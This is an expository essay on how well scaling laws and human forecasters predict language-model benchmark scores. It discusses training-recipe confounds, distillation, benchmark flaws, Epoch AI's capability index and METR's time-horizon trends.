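Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected details of the data and architecture of 92 released models. Adding these details to model size and training token count improved their predictions of benchmark scores by 3 to 28 percent, depending on the benchmark. One useful detail was the proportion of code in the training data, and 15 to 25 percent gave the best balance between language and programming tasks.

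The recipe could have a large effect even if accounting for it improved predictions only slightly. If newer models are trained on both more tokens and better data, token count largely predicts data quality. Adding data quality to the analysis might then barely improve the predictions, but leaving it out would still make the estimated effect of tokens far too large.

Recipes also differ in how much they train models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this difference in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. At equal training compute, newer models did better than older ones on MMLU and GSM8K, but this advantage largely disappeared after the researchers tuned every model on the same task-related data.

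With more of the extra tuning on a task, models' scores began to rise at smaller scales and the apparent emergence gradually faded. Some thresholds in released models may therefore depend on how familiar each model is with the type of question, much as OLMo 2's sudden gain seems to have come from learning to answer with a letter.

If newer model families have had more practice on benchmark tasks and also have more compute, practice confounds the estimated effect of compute. Practice can also raise a model's capability measures without improving its performance on the harder task, so Ruan's method would predict too high a score on that task. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for test questions leaking into training data.

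Zhang's team tested for a related problem on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They predicted AIME scores from scores on the older MATH-500 benchmark, then checked whether models released after the AIME questions became public did better than predicted. Among the 90 models, the later ones had a small advantage, but it could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.15). The test would also miss any practice that raised scores on both benchmarks.

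### Small models that learn from larger ones

Giving each family its own starting level removes differences that affect all its models equally, but companies often make their small models differently from their large ones. Qwen3's smaller chat models learned from the outputs of larger ones. Google trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models to match a larger model's predictions, but trained the 27-billion-parameter one on text in the ordinary way. Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models by removing parts of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, then trained them further using outputs from that model and a 70-billion-parameter one.

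This kind of training, called distillation, usually narrows the gap between small and large models, so a developer who trains every size from scratch could see a larger gain from scale than the released family shows. The 6ND rule also leaves out the compute that went into the larger model, so a distilled model looks more efficient than it is.

These families are already in the data. Ruan's preregistered test included Gemma 2 models, and Cai and colleagues predicted the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model from a smaller Gemma 2 model. Both were distilled, so the comparison is fairer than one that includes the 27-billion-parameter model, which was not. Ruan's team notes that its method also ignores differences within families.

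### Differences in test settings

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that presents a test to a model and processes the model's answers, and on settings such as the prompt. By Ruan's fitted laws, for example, a prompt that asks for written reasoning raises the largest Llama 2 model's GSM8K score by 44 points. An analyst who combined scores from different settings could mistake such a difference for an effect of compute, especially if the companies with the largest models also used the most favorable settings.

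The same problem affects part of Ruan's data. Most of the open models' scores came from shared leaderboards with common settings, but for GPT-4 and Claude the team had to rely mainly on scores the companies published. If those companies chose more favorable settings, the capability measures for their models would be too high. Running every model under one harness avoids this, although a common harness can suit one company's models better than another's.

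## Forecasts checked against later models

A forecaster can test a curve fitted to released models by leaving the largest or newest models out of the fit and predicting their scores (a backtest), or by publishing a forecast and waiting for new models. Both tests measure how well the forecaster predicts the scores of the models companies release. Because those models can differ in training recipe as well as scale, neither test isolates the effect of scale.

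### Averages, distance and time

David Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, backtested forecasts on models from eleven architectures, whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. Extrapolating across a tenfold increase in compute gave an average error of 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult BIG-bench tasks. The average error for individual BIG-bench tasks was 18 points, though these predictions were still better than chance.

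Combining tasks helps because some of the errors cancel out. If the errors on n tasks each have a standard deviation s, and any two of them have a correlation ρ, the error in the average has a standard deviation of

s·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With s at 18 points and independent errors, the average over 23 tasks would have an error of about 3.8 points. Owen's 6 points correspond to a correlation of about 0.07 between the errors on different tasks. This is only a rough guide, because his figures are average absolute errors and his single tasks include some from outside BIG-Bench Hard. With that correlation, even a thousand tasks would leave an error of almost 5 points. Averaging can't remove an error that affects every task, such as when a company's unusually good data raises all of its model's scores above the forecast.

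Errors also depend on how far the forecast extrapolates in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a formula to checkpoints below a compute limit, predicts the pass rate of the most expensive model, and then repeats this with higher limits. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. This result covers one benchmark and one set of models. A factor of 100 is a short range in this field, since each numbered GPT model before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, according to Epoch AI.

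A curve can go out of date even for models within the compute range it was fitted on. The boundary that Zhang and colleagues fitted, for example, shifted mainly on MATH and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. Before tuning, models score far below the boundary on these two benchmarks but close to it on MMLU-Pro. The forecasts therefore went wrong where tuning matters most, which suggests that the tuning recipes had changed rather than that the curve had the wrong shape.

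### Forecasts of coding agents

Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to forecast how well the best models would do as agents. Two predicted the benchmark score directly, one from training compute and the other from release date. The other four used compute or date to predict an intermediate measure, which they then converted into a score. That measure was either the first principal component of standard benchmark scores or an Elo rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer.

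Pimpale's team made their published projections by predicting Elo rating from release date, then benchmark score from Elo rating. They did not use compute in the calculation, so the projections could be right or wrong regardless of how scaling affects a model's score.

One of their targets was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python software projects. An agent solves a problem by changing the code so that it passes a set of tests. The team projected that by early 2026 non-specialized agents would solve 55 percent of the problems and agents set up to get the most out of their models would solve 85 percent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a best score of 80.9 percent at the end of 2025, so the higher projection was about 4 points too high. The best score isn't a test of the lower projection, which was for simpler agents.

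Other forecasters overshot by more. The median forecast in the survey that Epoch analyzed was 88 percent by the end of 2025. On the prediction site Metaculus, 15 forecasters at one point expected 90 percent by January 7, 2026 (*When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)*, 2024).

Faulty problems in the benchmark may explain much of the forecast error. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems were faulty and doubted that these were holding scores down, although the models it had tested had together solved only 87 percent of the problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 problems correctly could therefore score as low as 84 percent.

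A model could still pass a faulty test by reproducing the original programmers' fix, and the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A score near 90 percent might therefore have reflected memory as well as skill. Missing by 4 points on a benchmark with these flaws is weak evidence against the curve behind the forecast. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that developers have since moved to a harder benchmark with more programming languages.

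### Forecasts by people

Human forecasters can account for things that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a new training method. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters on Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. His *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares their forecasts for June 30, 2022 with the results. On MATH, they predicted 12.7 percent and the best model reached 50.3 percent. On MMLU, they predicted 57.1 percent and the best model reached about 68 percent. The forecasters had given scores this high a very low probability on both benchmarks.

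Models improved slightly faster than predicted at recognizing actions in videos, but slightly slower than predicted at classifying images altered to fool them.

The size of the error in the MATH forecast depends heavily on the date. Google announced Minerva, which set the new record, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7 percent, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), so the same forecast would have been too high a day earlier.

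Google made Minerva by training PaLM, an existing model, further on about 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Minerva also took a majority vote among many attempts at each problem. The forecasters had therefore missed changes in how the model was trained and in how much compute it used to answer. They also had little to extrapolate from, since few models had tried MATH by 2021 and their scores were close to zero.

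Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and recorded his reasoning. The best MATH score rose to 69.6 percent, near the middle of his predicted range, but some of his reasoning was wrong. He had estimated the gain from making the model larger with the training data held constant, although developers usually train larger models on more text. He had also not expected the new record holder, a tuned version of GPT-4, to train on far less mathematical text than Minerva. The first mistake lowered his forecast and the second raised it, so they partly canceled out.

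The survey that Epoch analyzed asked 421 people, mostly readers of the website AI Digest, to forecast the best scores at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
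| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best scores to 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 24 percent on FrontierMath, so later respondents had an easier time forecasting those two benchmarks.

The largest forecasting error was on Cybench. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and found two likely causes, neither of which concerns how models respond to scale. Some respondents had judged the test to be hard without extrapolating from past scores. Many had also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

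RE-Bench has seven tasks, scored so that 1 matches a human expert baseline. The forecast was close to the final figure, but that figure comes from only five of the tasks and one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's or OpenAI's newest models might have scored higher, which would have made the forecast too low.

A panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute also underestimated progress on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The panel forecast 14 percent, and models reached 33 percent. However, the benchmark's organizers keep adding problems, so the forecast and the result may not refer to the same set. Some of the gap could come from easier problems rather than better models.

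### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Forecasters who start from compute also have to guess how much of it the next model will use. OpenAI's recent models show that this guess can be badly wrong.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. In the table accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 has 125.8 points and GPT-4.5 has 137.2. GPT-5 scores almost 13 points higher than GPT-4.5, even though it probably used less training compute.

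The same table gives a rough idea of what compute alone might add. Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters has 115.5 points and the one with 405 billion has 127.7. Meta trained both on about 15 trillion tokens, so the larger one used about 50 times the compute, and each tenfold increase added about 7 points. (The estimate for the smaller model could be off by 20 points, so this slope is very uncertain.)

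A forecaster in 2024 who used this slope and assumed that GPT-5 would follow OpenAI's pattern of using 100 times its predecessor's compute would have predicted about 140 points. That forecast would have been too low despite assuming far too much compute, because the recipe improved so much. If the recipe had improved less, GPT-5 could have scored exactly 140, and the forecast would have seemed to confirm the compute trend.

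Epoch AI credits the tuning methods behind reasoning models for the improvement. Until about September 2024, most companies used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for later tuning. The new techniques made extra tuning much more valuable. Epoch estimates that they let a developer match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though the data is limited and the figure varies between benchmarks.

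The compute comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. But even counting the experiments, comparing the two models would not isolate the effect of scale, because their training recipes differ.

GPT-4.5 disappointed some people. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. But GPT-4.5 scores 3 points higher on the index than Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scale could have improved GPT-4.5 on most tests while leaving it behind in coding, the skill that mattered most to customers.

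A missed forecast for a release doesn't by itself refute a scaling law. The law predicts the effect of more compute under one recipe, and OpenAI has not published results for GPT-5's recipe at several scales. A successful forecast doesn't confirm a scaling law either, since GPT-4.5 landed on tmychow's trend line after two years of changes to OpenAI's data and tuning. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 and Meta's for Llama 3 were better tests because each company controlled the recipe and knew how much compute it would use. The preregistered tests by Ruan and colleagues predicted results from the new models' own benchmark scores, so they did not test forecasts made from compute alone.

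### Trends that depend on the starting date

The best score on Epoch's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which Epoch describes as an acceleration of about 90 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.3 in April 2024. Extending the earlier trend from that score would have given a prediction of about 138 for August 2025, when GPT-5 came out and scored 150. The prediction would have been too low because companies had begun to improve their models in a new way.

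More training compute can explain little of that acceleration. Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. o3 scores 146.8 on the index, 21 points more than GPT-4. At Llama 3.1's rate of 7 points for each tenfold increase in compute, tripling the compute would add only about 3 points.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each one to early data, predicting the following six months, and then repeating this with more data. On three of the four measures of progress, the most accurate method used two straight lines, one for models trained to reason and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves did almost as well, so the results do not settle how fast progress will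 be.

The researchers stress that, within a few months, companies did more reinforcement learning and models began to write out their reasoning and use more compute for each answer. These changes usually came together in the same models, so comparing the two lines doesn't separate their effects. The dates also don't match exactly, since the fitted acceleration on the index began in April 2024 and OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September.

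Epoch AI finds that non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year since September 2024, compared with 14 for the best models overall. But companies moved much of their effort to reasoning models during that time, which may be part of why non-reasoning models improved more slowly. Their trend therefore can't serve as a control.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use other tools. Epoch suggests that companies have done little reinforcement learning for this kind of setting. However, there was only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

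The starting date matters even more for METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI models can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on which models enter the fit. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is 320 minutes. The last column extends each trend from that estimate:

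| Models included | Doubling time | Predicted horizon after one more year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

The forecasts differ almost fivefold although all three use METR's estimates. Growth may have sped up, which would make the oldest models a poor guide. But shorter periods contain fewer models, so a few unusual ones can change the slope more. None of the three doubling times separates the effect of larger training runs from the effects of reinforcement learning, reasoning and better agent software.

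Changing the test can change the trend even when the models stay the same. For the January 2026 update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Mainly because of such changes, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. In March, METR lowered some recent estimates by up to 20 percent after finding an error in its statistical model. A forecast that matched one version of the trend could therefore have missed the next only because METR had changed its tasks or corrected its analysis.

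Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on January 14. Within weeks she judged her software engineering forecasts much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She later concluded that she had also been wrong to predict that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but when she rechecked, she found that result more ambiguous (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

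Her software forecast may have failed because she expected slower growth, but the measurements were also becoming less precise. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. The set had only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. For Claude Opus 4.5, the uncertainty range ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so the starting point for a forecast could be off by a factor of two.
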